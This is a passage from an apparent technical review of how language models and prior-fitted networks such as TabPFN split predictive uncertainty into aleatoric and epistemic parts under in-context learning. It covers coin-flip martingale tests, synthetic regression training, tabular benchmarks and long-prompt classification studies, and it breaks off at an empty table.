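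In the main version of this task, the labels are hardly noisy. The crescents are at least 0.5 apart, and the random scatter has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Halfway between them the two labels are equally likely, but moving just 0.1 towards one crescent makes its label roughly 150 times as likely as the other. Label noise is therefore confined to a very thin strip, where examples almost never fall. Most of a forecaster's doubt near the boundary should be about where the boundary runs, and more examples would reduce it. If the aleatoric estimate is also high outside that strip, it is measuring ignorance there. Jayasekera and colleagues also ran a version with a scatter of 0.4, where the crescents overlap and a broad band of aleatoric uncertainty is appropriate.

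### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

Chung and colleagues ran a different kind of test on the crescents. They altered the prompt in ways meant to affect only one part of the uncertainty, and checked whether only that part changed. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and split the uncertainty with Jayasekera and colleagues' method.

| Change to the prompt | Aleatoric estimate in larger models | Epistemic estimate in larger models |
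|---|---|---|
| Flip up to half of the example labels | Rose | Changed little |
| Give examples near the boundary a third label, meaning "both" | Rose, then dropped at the last setting, which had no examples with the third label | No clear trend |
| Move the query away from both crescents | Mostly unchanged | Rose |
| Move the query towards the boundary | Rose | Rose |
| Raise the number of examples from 0 to 50 | Fell | Fell |

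The separation was clean only in the larger models, typically those above 7 billion parameters. In smaller ones, both estimates moved whatever the change. (For queries far from the crescents, an appendix states the reverse, that epistemic uncertainty was stable and aleatoric uncertainty rose. Since it goes on to recommend the test for controlling epistemic uncertainty, this is probably a slip.)

Epistemic uncertainty rose at far queries even though the labels there are almost certain under the process that generated the data. The queries moved straight up from the top of one crescent and straight down from the bottom of the other, by as much as 2.2 units. A forecaster that knew the process would be confident about these points. The larger Qwen2.5 models behaved more like a forecaster that trusts only nearby examples and is therefore uncertain far from them. This fits the earlier comparison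 of proxies, in which the local RBF kernel came closest to the models' total uncertainty on the crescents.

Label flips are an imperfect test because they also make the rule harder to learn. Suppose only two rules are possible, they always give opposite labels, and each is equally likely at first. The forecaster knows how often labels flip and has seen one example.

| Share of labels flipped | Aleatoric part (nats) | Epistemic part | Estimated epistemic part, repeating the query |
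|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 30% | 0.611 | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

As more labels are flipped, the epistemic part should rise and then fall. It rises because noisy examples leave it unclear which rule is right, and it returns to zero when half the labels are flipped because both rules then give each label a 50% chance. The estimator makes this rise and fall look smaller, since a noisy auxiliary answer reveals little about the rule. An epistemic estimate that barely changes as labels are flipped may therefore reflect the method as much as the model. This doesn't cast doubt on the rise in the aleatoric estimate, which an ideal forecaster would also show.

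At the strongest setting, the query that moves towards the boundary ends up about 0.12 from the opposite crescent, where the label is clear again. Chung and colleagues left this test and the one that varies the number of examples out of their final protocol, because neither changed one part of the uncertainty alone.

### The same changes in word questions

Chung and colleagues extended the tests to language by building multiple-choice questions from WordNet, a database of English words and how their meanings relate. In one question, the choices for a type of debris are "leg of lamb", "sexton", "shopper" and "slack", and the answer is slack, a kind of coal waste. One set of questions has a single right answer out of four, and another has two. Each prompt contained 10 solved examples.

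In the ambiguity test, the query always had two right answers, and Chung and colleagues varied how many of the examples had one right answer and how many had two. They scored each uncertainty measure by its rank correlation with the mix of examples, where 1 means the two always rise together. Their estimate, based on the activity of a few attention heads, scored 0.64 on LLaMA2-7B, 0.44 on the 13-billion-parameter version and 0.29 on the 70-billion one. Total entropy scored 0.51, 0.43 and 0.21. Both measures scored lower on larger models, contrary to the pattern on the crescents.

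Label flips gave the opposite trend. On questions with one right answer, both their estimate and total entropy tracked the share of flipped labels far better on LLaMA2-70B, where their estimate reached 0.80, than on LLaMA2-7B. The 13-billion-parameter version fell in between, at 0.42 and 0.39 respectively. Because total entropy improved too, most of the gain must come from larger models reacting more to wrong labels, not from a better split of the uncertainty. Size isn't the only factor, since Qwen2.5-7B, which is about a year newer than LLaMA2-7B, scored 0.75 against the older model's 0.17.

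It isn't clear that a higher score is better. Chung and colleagues flipped 0%, 30%, 60%, 90% or 100% of the labels. With four choices, labels are most random when three-quarters of them are wrong. If a flipped label is equally likely to be any of the three wrong choices, the true entropies at those five levels are 0, 0.94, 1.33, 1.31 and 1.10 nats. Entropy is lower at 100% because the examples then rule out the right answer. A perfect estimate of the entropy would therefore have a rank correlation of only 0.6 with the share of flipped labels, below LLaMA2-70B's 0.80. A model that lost confidence with every wrong label, without learning how the labels had changed, could score higher than one that learned the pattern exactly.

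The test for epistemic uncertainty has a different weakness. It rewords questions and adds stray characters, which makes them harder to read without making the task any less determined by the examples. Moving a query away from the crescents is a test with the same name, but it puts the query in a region where the examples provide little information. The small differences between measures on the reworded questions are therefore weak evidence about far queries.

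### Does uncertainty about a coin shrink fast enough?

Falck and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty is the right size, whereas the experiments described so far tested whether it moves in the right direction. Unlike Jayasekera and colleagues, they stated in their prompts what kind of process generated the data. One prompt began by describing the data as independent tosses of a coin that lands on 1 with an unknown probability. Because the model had been given the right assumptions, it was fair to compare it with an exact Bayesian forecaster.

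They tested GPT-3 (2020), GPT-3.5 (2022), and GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B (all 2023). Their martingale test works as follows:

1. Show the model 20, 50 or 100 coin flips, in a new random order each time.
2. Have it continue the sequence 200 times, for either half as many flips as it saw or twice as many.
3. Compare the share of heads in the first and second halves of the continuations. On average the two should match.
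4. Check also that a generated flip is related equally strongly to the flip just after it and to later ones.
5. Run the same procedure on an exact Bayesian forecaster, and see whether the model's results fall within the range that chance would produce.

The models generally succeeded on short coin continuations. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed when the coin landed heads 30% or 50% of the time. The models failed more often on long continuations, but those failures are weaker evidence against them than they seem. A model with just a 1% chance of going off course at each flip would do so at least once in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations. Falck and colleagues focus on short continuations for this reason, and they discard outlying continuations before computing the results.

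Language models can fail even on short sequences of numbers. Given 100 readings from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when it generated 50 more, and GPT-3.5 failed in other settings. Numbers are harder than coin flips because each reading takes several tokens, and the model has to get the relation between those tokens right. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also both failed a test with patient records, in which 70% of people with a fever and 30% of people without one had a disease.

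This suggests that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is more trustworthy in the yes-or-no results than in the regression results. Jayasekera and colleagues generate only one auxiliary answer at a time and average over orderings, so their method avoids the long continuations where models do worst. But models have trouble with numbers even in short continuations, and the method doesn't avoid that problem.

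Falck and colleagues then measured how quickly epistemic uncertainty shrinks. They used a fair coin because all the models had roughly passed the short test with it. After n flips, each model generated n/2 more, and this was repeated many times. They measured how much the share of heads varied between continuations using the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results. For an exact forecaster that starts by treating every bias as equally likely, this range should be about 0.25 after 20 flips and 0.12 after 100.

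For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, the spread shrank more slowly than it should have. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when given few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate but did not match it. These two had also done best on the martingale tests for coins.

The measure is a blunt test of epistemic uncertainty. Even if a forecaster knew the coin's bias exactly, the share of heads in n/2 flips would vary by chance, and this accounts for about 70% of the variance that an ideal forecaster would show. A model that was wrongly certain the coin was fair would produce a spread that shrank at the right rate and was only 15% to 18% too narrow. The test could therefore easily miss a model with no epistemic uncertainty, so the near-match for GPT-3 and Mistral-7B is weaker evidence than it seems. The slow decline in the other two models is more informative, because a departure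 from the ideal rate has to be large to be visible despite the chance variation.

This is consistent with the finding that estimates of epistemic uncertainty fall as examples accumulate, but the auxiliary-query method is biased, so it is poorly suited to checking how fast they should fall.

### How close is close enough?

One response to the failed tests is that models should not be expected to match a Bayesian forecaster exactly. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* proposes measuring the total gap between the model's predictions and the forecaster's over a whole sequence. The gap at each step is a KL divergence, and the sum is the extra length of a message that encodes the data using the model's predictions instead of the forecaster's. If the sum is small, the model predicts almost as well as the forecaster, even if the order of the examples affects its answers.

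That is a reasonable standard for prediction, but splitting uncertainty into its parts requires a stricter one. Suppose the gap averages 0.01 nats per flip. Over 100 flips of a fair coin it adds up to 1 nat, which is small beside the 69 nats of entropy in the flips. But after 100 balanced flips, the epistemic part of the next forecast is only 0.005 nats, so an error too small to matter for predicting the coin would be twice as large as the quantity we want to measure. Falck and colleagues make a similar point about their own tests. With n examples, the variance that represents epistemic uncertainty is of order 1/n, so departures from the martingale property must be much smaller than 1/n for the variance to be a meaningful measure.

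Estimates of epistemic uncertainty should therefore be most reliable when that uncertainty is high, as with short prompts and queries far from the examples. However, the auxiliary-query method also mislabels the most epistemic uncertainty as noise in these cases.

### The age of the models

All the models in these three sets of experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Chung and colleagues published in 2026 but tested Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, both from 2023, and Qwen2.5. Kim and colleagues extended the martingale approach in June 2026, but they traced drift in Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. These results don't show how the leading models of 2025 and 2026 would split their uncertainty on the same tasks.

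Newer models do not necessarily do better. The jump from LLaMA2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B on flipped labels suggests that reactions to noisy examples can change a great deal within a year. On the coin tests, however, the largest GPT-3 stayed closest to Bayesian behavior, GPT-3.5 did worse, and GPT-4 did worse still. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, may be responsible. If so, a chat model could be much better than its predecessors at answering questions but worse at representing the uncertainty that remains after a few coin flips.

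## Transformers trained to predict from examples

When GPT-4's predictions for a series of coin flips differ from a Bayesian forecaster's, it may be updating badly, or it may have a sensible prior that the researchers didn't guess. Training small transformers on synthetic tasks removes this ambiguity, because the researchers know the prior and can often calculate the ideal prediction.

Training also pushes the network towards that prediction. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, considers a network whose loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true output. Its average loss is

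constant + E[ KL(ideal prediction ‖ network's prediction) ]

The constant is the ideal forecaster's average loss. The other term is the average KL divergence between the two predictions, which is zero only if the network matches the ideal forecaster, including its epistemic uncertainty. But E is an average over prompts from the training distribution. The network's prediction for a prompt that never occurs in training doesn't affect the loss, so that prediction could be anything.

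### Predicting the answer and its spread

Many experiments of this kind train a network to output a single number. Liu and colleagues trained theirs to output a mean ŷ and a standard deviation σ̂, with the loss

ln σ̂ + (y − ŷ)² / (2σ̂²)

Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the probability density that a normal distribution with that mean and spread gives to y. The logarithm penalizes wide predictions, and the fraction penalizes errors that are large relative to the predicted spread. For example, if a network's squared errors average 4, its average loss is 2 with σ̂ = 1, 1.51 with σ̂ = 4, and 1.19 with σ̂ = 2. The loss is always lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error, so the best σ̂² is the total variance, and the network doesn't have to estimate separately how much of it is noise.

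The tasks were linear functions of eight variables, with noise whose standard deviation varied from prompt to prompt but was usually close to 1. One network trained on a pool of 4,096 tasks, each a combination of a function and a noise level, and another on a pool of 65,536. On prompts from the training distribution, with up to 100 examples, both predicted the mean and the spread almost as well as the ideal forecaster, and the network trained on the larger pool came closer. Errors on individual prompts can cancel out in an average, so Liu and colleagues also compared the predicted spreads prompt by prompt, and they were still close to the ideal forecaster's.

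Short prompts best reveal what a network learned about noise during training. A linear function of eight variables can pass exactly through any seven examples, so the leftover errors are all zero and can't be used to estimate the noise. A network that still predicts the right spread must have stored the usual noise level in its weights. The ideal forecaster also depends on its prior when there are so few examples.

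### Why a close match proves little

To test whether the networks were doing Bayesian inference, Liu and colleagues changed the noise to about 0.5, 2 or 4. The ideal forecaster adapts to such changes, but the networks' predictions differed from the forecaster's. The gap was wider when the noise changed more and when the training pool was smaller. With noise of 4, the network trained on 4,096 tasks predicted much the same spread as it did for ordinary prompts. The network trained on 65,536 tasks came closer to the ideal.

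The match on ordinary prompts could hardly have ruled this out, because the noise level varied little in training. It was between about 0.85 and 1.23 in 90% of tasks. A forecaster that knew the function but always reported the same spread would have an average training loss only 0.013 nats higher than one that also knew the exact noise level. Learning to infer the noise level from the prompt would therefore have barely reduced the networks' training loss. With noise of 4, the difference between the two forecasters would be 5.7 nats.

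Even an exact forecaster corrects its noise estimate slowly here, because its prior for the noise carries as much weight as 40 readings. If the noise is 4 and the forecaster already knows the function, it will report a spread of about 2.0 after 10 examples and 3.5 after 100. A fair test has to compare the network with this forecaster at each prompt length, since a network that reported 3.5 after 100 examples would match the exact forecaster despite underestimating the noise.

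Liu and colleagues conclude that the trained networks do not perform Bayesian inference on shifted tasks, but that conclusion depends on the prior used for comparison. Their ideal forecaster allows for any noise level, whereas the networks were trained only on the levels in their task pools. The highest level would typically be about 1.6 in a pool of 4,096 tasks and about 1.8 in a pool of 65,536. An exact Bayesian forecaster that considered only those tasks would never infer that the noise was 4. The smaller network's failure is therefore compatible with Bayesian inference under a narrow prior, but the larger network's partial success needs another explanation.

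This objection doesn't change the more general point that low loss on the training distribution is not enough to determine what a network computes. The one-layer network described earlier, for example, divides by the average squared input from training instead of the prompt's own average. Liu and colleagues also use the theory of such networks to derive a case in which the loss on shifted tasks rises while the training loss is still falling. More training can therefore make a network worse on unfamiliar tasks without the training loss showing it.

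### How many tasks the network has seen

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested directly which prior a network acquires. Their tasks were also linear functions of eight variables, with a noise variance of 0.25 and up to 16 examples per prompt. They varied the number of distinct functions in training from a handful to about a million, and compared each network with two exact forecasters. The "pool forecaster" believes that only the training functions exist, and averages them according to how well they fit the prompt. The ridge forecaster allows every linear function, with a normal prior on the weights. (Its predictions are those of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.)

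With up to about 64 training functions, the network behaved like the pool forecaster, doing very well on functions from training and badly on new ones. With more functions it moved towards the ridge forecaster, even though imitating the pool forecaster would have lowered its training loss. Training on more prompts from the same functions made the network more like the pool forecaster if the number of functions was below a threshold, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like the ridge forecaster if it was above. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of variables doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. It was lower for a smaller network and when training penalized large weights more strongly.

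This helps to explain the larger network's partial success on unfamiliar noise. The threshold for eight variables falls between the pools of 4,096 and 65,536 tasks, although it may be in a different place for Liu and colleagues, who used a different loss. Above that threshold, a network can predict as if its prior were broader than the set of tasks it was trained on.

Raventós and colleagues measured only point predictions, but the difference between the two forecasters matters at least as much for uncertainty. If the pool forecaster has 64 training functions and is given a long prompt from a new function, it will settle on the nearest training function, which in eight dimensions typically misses by an average squared error of about 4. By then its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero, so it predicts a variance of 0.25, the noise alone, while its squared errors average more than 4. Even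 with 32,768 functions, the nearest would typically miss by about 0.8, three times the noise variance. The ridge forecaster has no such limit, and its predicted variance and actual error both approach 0.25 as examples accumulate.

An older result also suggests that networks can go beyond their training tasks. Garg and colleagues trained a network on only 10,000 linear functions of 20 variables. Its error on new functions was nearly as small as that of a network trained with a fresh function in every prompt. Predicting with the nearest training function would have given an error of about 0.5, where always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

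### Longer prompts

Liu and colleagues tested how unseen position codes affect the predicted spread by training networks on prompts with at most 44 examples, then giving them prompts with up to 100. The networks used the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The spread became much less accurate beyond 44 examples in networks with GPT-2's built-in position codes, but stayed close to the ideal in networks without codes.

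They also trained versions in which the position codes started from a random point in each prompt. These networks had been trained on the codes for later positions but never on longer prompts, and they also did much better beyond 44 examples. The failure therefore seems to come mostly from the unfamiliar codes rather than the number of examples.

Generalizing to shorter prompts was harder. Networks trained only on prompts with at least 45 examples made worse predictions when given fewer than 20, even without position codes. Anyone plotting uncertainty against the number of examples should therefore know which lengths the network trained on, because a sudden change in the curve may come from those lengths rather than from what the examples reveal about the task.

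### Far queries

The classic tests of query shift, by Garg and colleagues in 2022, measured only errors. When the query was at right angles to every example, the network answered close to 0, as an ideal forecaster with no information would. A forecaster certain that the answer was 0 would give the same answer, and a single output can't distinguish the two cases. The result therefore shows that the network had a good prior mean, but not whether it was uncertain.

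Garg and colleagues also tested larger queries without changing the examples. The error grew little until the query was about twice its usual size, and then rose gradually. With 40 noiseless examples of a linear function of 20 variables, the ideal forecaster has no uncertainty, whatever the query's size. All of the growth in error therefore comes from the network's imperfect computation, and no theory of the task would predict it. If such a network had a second output that matched the ideal forecaster's uncertainty, that output would stay at zero as the error grew.

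Scaling the examples and the query together increased the error much more. With 40 examples, tripling every input raised the error from 0.0006 to 0.58. Tripling the function's weights instead, which triples the outputs but leaves the inputs unchanged, raised it only to 0.028. The one-layer network fails in the same way.

More varied training helps transformers handle unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues drew each training prompt's input variances at random between 0 and 2, rather than using one fixed value. The network then performed better on several unfamiliar input distributions, including one in which every variance was 4. Their tests still shifted the examples and the query together, so they don't show what spread the network would predict for a single distant query after ordinary examples, which is the case where an ideal forecaster's uncertainty depends most on its assumptions.

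### When ignorance of the task counts as noise

One experiment seems to contradict the expected pattern altogether. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026), transformers learned rules of the form

z = (ax + by) mod 29

where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. Each prompt had its own hidden pair (a, b), and its examples were triples (x, y, z). The networks trained on prompts with 32 examples, and Qchohi and Rossi then tested them with 1 to 32. Accuracy rose steadily. Aleatoric uncertainty fell and then leveled off, while epistemic uncertainty rose at first and then fell sharply.

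The rule has no noise, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is always zero. If all 841 possible pairs (a, b) are equally likely, an ideal forecaster with no examples gives each of the 29 answers the same probability for almost any query. Its uncertainty is then 3.37 nats, all of it epistemic. One example leaves 29 possible pairs. For most queries, those pairs give 29 different answers, so the uncertainty doesn't change. A second example usually identifies the rule, and the uncertainty drops to zero.

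The difference arises because Qchohi and Rossi defined epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the network's weights. They drew versions of the network from an approximate posterior over those weights and gave each one the same prompt. Doubt about the task therefore counts as aleatoric when all the versions share it.

Two versions of the weights are enough to reproduce the whole pattern.

| State of the two versions | Total (nats) | Average entropy ("aleatoric") | Disagreement ("epistemic") |
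|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has worked out the rule | 3.37 | 3.37 | 0 |
| One has worked it out, the other has not | 2.30 | 1.68 | 0.62 |
| Both have worked it out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average entropy falls from 3.37 nats to zero, although there was never any noise. The disagreement starts at zero, rises while some versions are ahead of others, and then returns to zero. The theorem that epistemic uncertainty falls on average doesn't apply to the disagreement, because the examples in the prompt don't update the distribution over weights.

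Qchohi and Rossi take the rise as a sign that known laws relating uncertainty to the amount of data need refining for in-context learning. The simpler explanation is that they measured a different kind of epistemic uncertainty. The rise was probably not caused by one particular approximation, since it appeared both with a posterior over all the weights and with one over the last layer alone, although its size differed.

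When they replaced a growing share of the example labels with random numbers but kept the query's answer clean, both the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the uncertainty rose. They found this surprising, since one might have expected mainly the epistemic part to rise. The same definition accounts for the result, because it counts doubt about the rule as aleatoric when all the versions share that doubt.

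Label noise also reduced the networks' accuracy more than it had to. If half the labels are random, the true rule still matches about 17 of 32 examples, while a typical wrong rule matches one, so a forecaster that allowed for such errors could easily find the true rule. These networks had trained only on clean examples, where a single mismatch rules out a candidate, and their accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased.

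Uncertainty about the weights is better suited to the paper's main question of when a network stops memorizing its training tasks and learns the general method. That change can come suddenly, long after the network has fitted its training data, and the disagreement between versions of the network collapsed at about the same time. Researchers could use the collapse to detect the change without knowing the right answers. But uncertainty about the weights is a poor guide to how unsure a trained network is after three examples.

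### Networks for real tables

The best-known prior-fitted network is TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022. It was trained on synthetic tables with at most 1,023 rows, but its predictions on real tables kept improving when users supplied more rows than that.

Nagler points out that the Bayesian account can't explain this, because we have no reason to expect a network to approximate a Bayesian forecaster at table sizes it never trained on. The alternative is to treat the trained network as a fixed formula that turns a table into a prediction, and to split its error into variance, which is how much the prediction changes from one random table to another, and bias, which is the error that remains after averaging the predictions over many tables.

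The variance vanishes with more rows if the influence of each single row shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of rows. The bias can vanish only if the prediction comes to depend mainly on rows near the query. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the true rule is y = x², and a predictor always answers with the average output in the table. With 100 rows, its answers vary by only about 0.03 from table to table, but they center on 0.33, while the right answer at x = 0 is 0. Adding rows reduces the variation, but the answers still center on 0.33. Nagler argues that the transformers in these networks ensure the first condition but not the second, and that making TabPFN rely more on nearby rows reduces its bias. This remedy can do little for a query that is far from every row in the table.

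Bias of this kind also occurs on real data. In *TabCUQ*, Shi, Liu and Guo (2026) used TabPFN to estimate the average effect of a particular mutation on a protein's stability from each of 20 random samples of 100 mutations. Six of the estimates were positive and 14 were negative. To measure such variation from a single table, they reran the network many times, adding random noise to the outputs before each run. On seven real datasets, nominal 95% intervals based on that variation alone contained the reference value only 61% to 84% of the time.

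The remedy widens each interval on both sides by the largest change that the added noise produced. This raised coverage to between 97% and 100%, with intervals about twice as wide as an ideal method would need. The reference values are approximate because they came from models fitted to much larger samples, but the original shortfall in coverage is large enough to show that the spread between plausible datasets can miss much of a network's error when there are few examples.

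### A split that depends on the update rule

TabPFN outputs a predictive distribution but doesn't split its uncertainty into two parts. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) split it by simulating a long series of further outputs at the query. They use the network only for the first prediction, which avoids the slowness and drift of ordinary long simulations. A fixed formula then updates the distribution after each simulated output and guarantees the martingale property.

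To provide this guarantee, the update formula sets how fast epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more rows, at a rate that depends on the number of input variables. Ten times as many rows reduce the spread to about 40% of its previous size with one variable, and to about 74% with ten. The rates come from statistical theory about smooth curves, and the method widens its intervals slightly to allow for bias. These choices are reasonable, but because the method assumes the decline with n, that decline isn't evidence that the network behaves well.

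Nagler and Rügamer's method accounts for a query's distance from the data only through TabPFN's first prediction. If TabPFN gives the same distribution for two queries in the same table, the method must divide the uncertainty between noise and lack of knowledge in the same way for both, even if one query lies among the rows and is noisy while the other lies far away and is unknown. The update formula has no other information to distinguish the two cases. Nagler and Rügamer prove that differences in the starting prediction dominate the result, and say that their method relies on that prediction being good. They report well-calibrated intervals in simulations, but average coverage over many queries is weak evidence of calibration on distant ones.

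### Does TabPFN's uncertainty shrink to the noise?

*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes on functions with known noise. One function calculates the weight of an aircraft wing from ten input variables. These are TabPFN's results, in units of the output's standard deviation.

| Noise | Examples | Average width of 95% interval | Width needed for noise alone | Typical error |
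|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100 | 0.164 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 0.005 | 400 | 0.082 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.294 | 0.196 | 0.070 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.224 | 0.196 | 0.057 |

With the higher noise, the interval narrows towards the width that the noise alone would produce and doesn't go below it. We can estimate the epistemic variance by treating the predictions as normal and subtracting the known noise variance. At both noise levels, the epistemic variance falls by a factor of about four when the number of examples quadruples, which matches the theoretical 1/n rate for a smooth task. With the higher noise and 400 examples, the interval implies a typical error of 0.057, which equals the observed error. With the lower noise, the intervals are too wide, and after 400 examples they imply an error of 0.021 when the actual error is 0.013.

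This is among the clearest evidence that a trained in-context learner can show the expected pattern at roughly the right scale, but it comes from one easy function. On other functions, how TabPFN compared with the Gaussian process depended on whether the Gaussian process had a suitable kernel. Johnson and colleagues scored each interval by its width plus a heavy penalty when the true value fell outside it, so lower is better. With 100 examples and low noise on the ten-variable Griewank function, a standard test for optimization methods, TabPFN scored 2.46 and the Gaussian process 0.11. With 400 examples on the Rosenbrock function, another standard test, TabPFN scored 0.50 and the Gaussian process 1.59.

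In a structural buckling problem with only 40 examples, the Gaussian process was badly overconfident. Its intervals had an average width of 0.04, and values that fell outside them accounted for nearly all of its score of 1.57 (lower is better). TabPFN's intervals were about 15 times as wide, almost never missed badly, and scored 0.66. With 160 examples, the Gaussian process scored 0.06 and TabPFN 0.16. TabPFN seems to be more cautious than the Gaussian process when data are few, which worsens its score slightly on hard functions and considerably on easy ones.

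### Tables far from the query

The test points in those comparisons covered the same range as the examples. Evidence from beyond that range is mostly about accuracy. *TabularMath* (2026) tested nine methods for tabular data on 100 families of problems based on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. For queries from the same range as the examples, TabPFN v2.5 explained a median of 99.9% of the variance in the answers. When the answers lay beyond that range, its median was 76%, and no other method's was positive. TabPFN was therefore following the trend beyond the examples, but it gave the exact answer only 7.8% of the time, and never in 70 of the families.

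An ideal forecaster would predict a wider spread for those queries unless the examples had already identified the formula. *TabularMath* scored only the answers, so it doesn't show whether TabPFN's spread widened as its errors grew. Its results and those of Johnson and colleagues are for version 2.5, and the successor described in *TabPFN-3* (2026) may behave differently.

*GOTabPFN* (2026), which adapts this kind of network to tables with very many columns, includes a small direct test of confidence. On a dataset called Colon, the network gave its most probable label an average probability of 97% for ordinary queries. That average fell to 81% for queries made of random noise, 80% for queries with scrambled columns, and 88% for blank queries. Average entropy rose from 0.11 nats for ordinary queries to between 0.36 and 0.45 for the three unfamiliar kinds.

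The network's output therefore reflects that the query is unusual. But a query made of random noise has no right label, and a forecaster that recognized this would base its probabilities on how common each label was in the examples. A confidence of 81% is too high unless one label made up about four-fifths of them. Of the three kinds of query, the network was most confident on blank ones, which contain no information.

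## Language tasks: from no examples to more than a hundred

A language model can usually tell praise from complaint without any examples, but its prediction for a positive review may be split among the labels "positive", "Positive", "good" and "1". If those four are equally likely, the entropy of the next token is 1.39 nats. One solved example can remove all of that entropy without changing how the model classifies any review, so a fall in entropy is harder to interpret on a language task than on a coin-flip task.

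### What a model learns from the first example

In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-30B on AG News, which involves sorting news stories into four topics. Average entropy was 3.92 with no examples, 0.65 with one, 0.60 with four and 0.44 with eight. Entropy over four labels can't exceed 1.39 nats, so most of the 3.92 must have come from tokens that weren't labels. Accuracy rose from 37% to 83% with the first example, and much of that gain probably also came from learning what an answer looks like.

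Uncertainty about format is still epistemic by the definition used here, because θ covers everything the examples reveal about the task. But a model can lose this uncertainty without learning anything about news.

Researchers can remove some of the format effect by rescaling the probabilities over the permitted labels. They can also replace the label names with arbitrary numbers, so that a model has to learn what each number means from the examples. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (2024) did this with GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and GPT-J's scores kept improving as the prompt grew to 16 examples. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes the examples in most of its tests as formatting guides only, but in three classification tasks with numbered labels, they are the only source for the meaning of each number.

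*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) tests for progress within a single prompt by checking whether the model gives the answers in later examples a higher probability than those in earlier ones. Learning the format would also raise the probability, though probably only over the first few examples.

### From four examples to 240

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) ran the main study of long prompts, *Uncertainty Unveiled*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Qwen1.5-7B, all without instruction training. The easy tasks, with 1 to 128 examples, were AG News, SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) and CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five options). The hard tasks, with up to 240 examples, were logic puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects. Every prompt began with an instruction that listed the labels or asked for an option letter.

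The first few examples removed most of the uncertainty on the easy tasks but had little effect on the puzzles. Wang and colleagues put the turning point at several hundred examples, but their figures for Llama suggest a more gradual and less regular change. Compared with its level at 4 examples, Llama's accuracy on the three-object puzzles was 9 points lower with 80 examples and 10 points higher with 240.

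They also counted the questions on which uncertainty rose or fell from its level with a four-example prompt by more than a set threshold. The table uses their longest prompts, which had 128 examples for the easy tasks and 240 for the puzzles.

| Model and task | Questions with lower uncertainty | Accuracy change from these | Questions with higher uncertainty | Accuracy change from these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
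| Mistral, SST-2 | 90.0% | +14.6 | 8.6% | −0.3 |
| Mistral, AG News | 78.8% | +12.5 | 16.5% | −2.8 |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 36.0% | +2.0 | 23.6% | −0.8 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 81.2% | +5.2 | 16.6% | −0.8 |
| Llama, three-object puzzles | 62.3% | +15.9 | 34.5% | −5.9 |
| Qwen1.5, SST-2 | 71.8% | −0.3 | 2.4% | −0.3 |
| Qwen1.5, CommonsenseQA | 15.0% | +0.4 | 72.6% | −2.4 |

The accuracy changes appear to be percentage points of all the questions in a task, not of each group. On the puzzles, most are multiples of 0.4, which is one question in 250. The small negative numbers therefore understate the drops within the smaller groups. For Mistral on AG News, uncertainty rose on 16.5% of the questions, and the loss of 2.8 points there means accuracy within that group fell by about 17 points. Accuracy rose by about 16 points on the questions where uncertainty fell. In this case the model became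 less certain where its answers got worse, as a user would want.

For Mistral on SST-2, accuracy rose by about 16 points in the large group and fell by 3 or 4 in the small one. It's more likely that the extra examples helped Mistral use the labels 0 and 1 consistently than that they taught it to recognize a good review, since LLaMA-30B was already 94% accurate on this task with two examples.

These are net changes, so they can hide confident errors. If more examples turn an uncertain right answer into a confident wrong one, that question counts as having lower uncertainty, and gains on other questions can outweigh the lost accuracy. Confidence can also rise without any overall gain in accuracy. For Qwen1.5 on SST-2, uncertainty fell on 72% of the questions while overall accuracy dropped by 0.6 points.

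Mistral's result on the seven-object puzzles looks even more extreme. Uncertainty fell on 96.5% of the questions, and the reported accuracy change is exactly zero. But the reported change is also zero at every other prompt length, which suggests that either the model kept choosing the same option or the entries are wrong. Some other entries can't be right. For example, for Mistral on the three-object puzzles with 80 examples, the two groups add up to 124% of the questions.

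### Which part of the uncertainty fell?

Wang and colleagues conclude that more examples help mainly by reducing epistemic uncertainty. They use Ling and colleagues' method, with six sets of examples for each prompt length. They also keep Ling and colleagues' reversed labels, calling the average entropy within one prompt "epistemic" and the disagreement between prompts "aleatoric".

Even with their labels, the conclusion doesn't hold throughout. These are their results for two larger models with instruction training, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

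| Model and task | Examples | Total entropy | Average within one prompt | Disagreement between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
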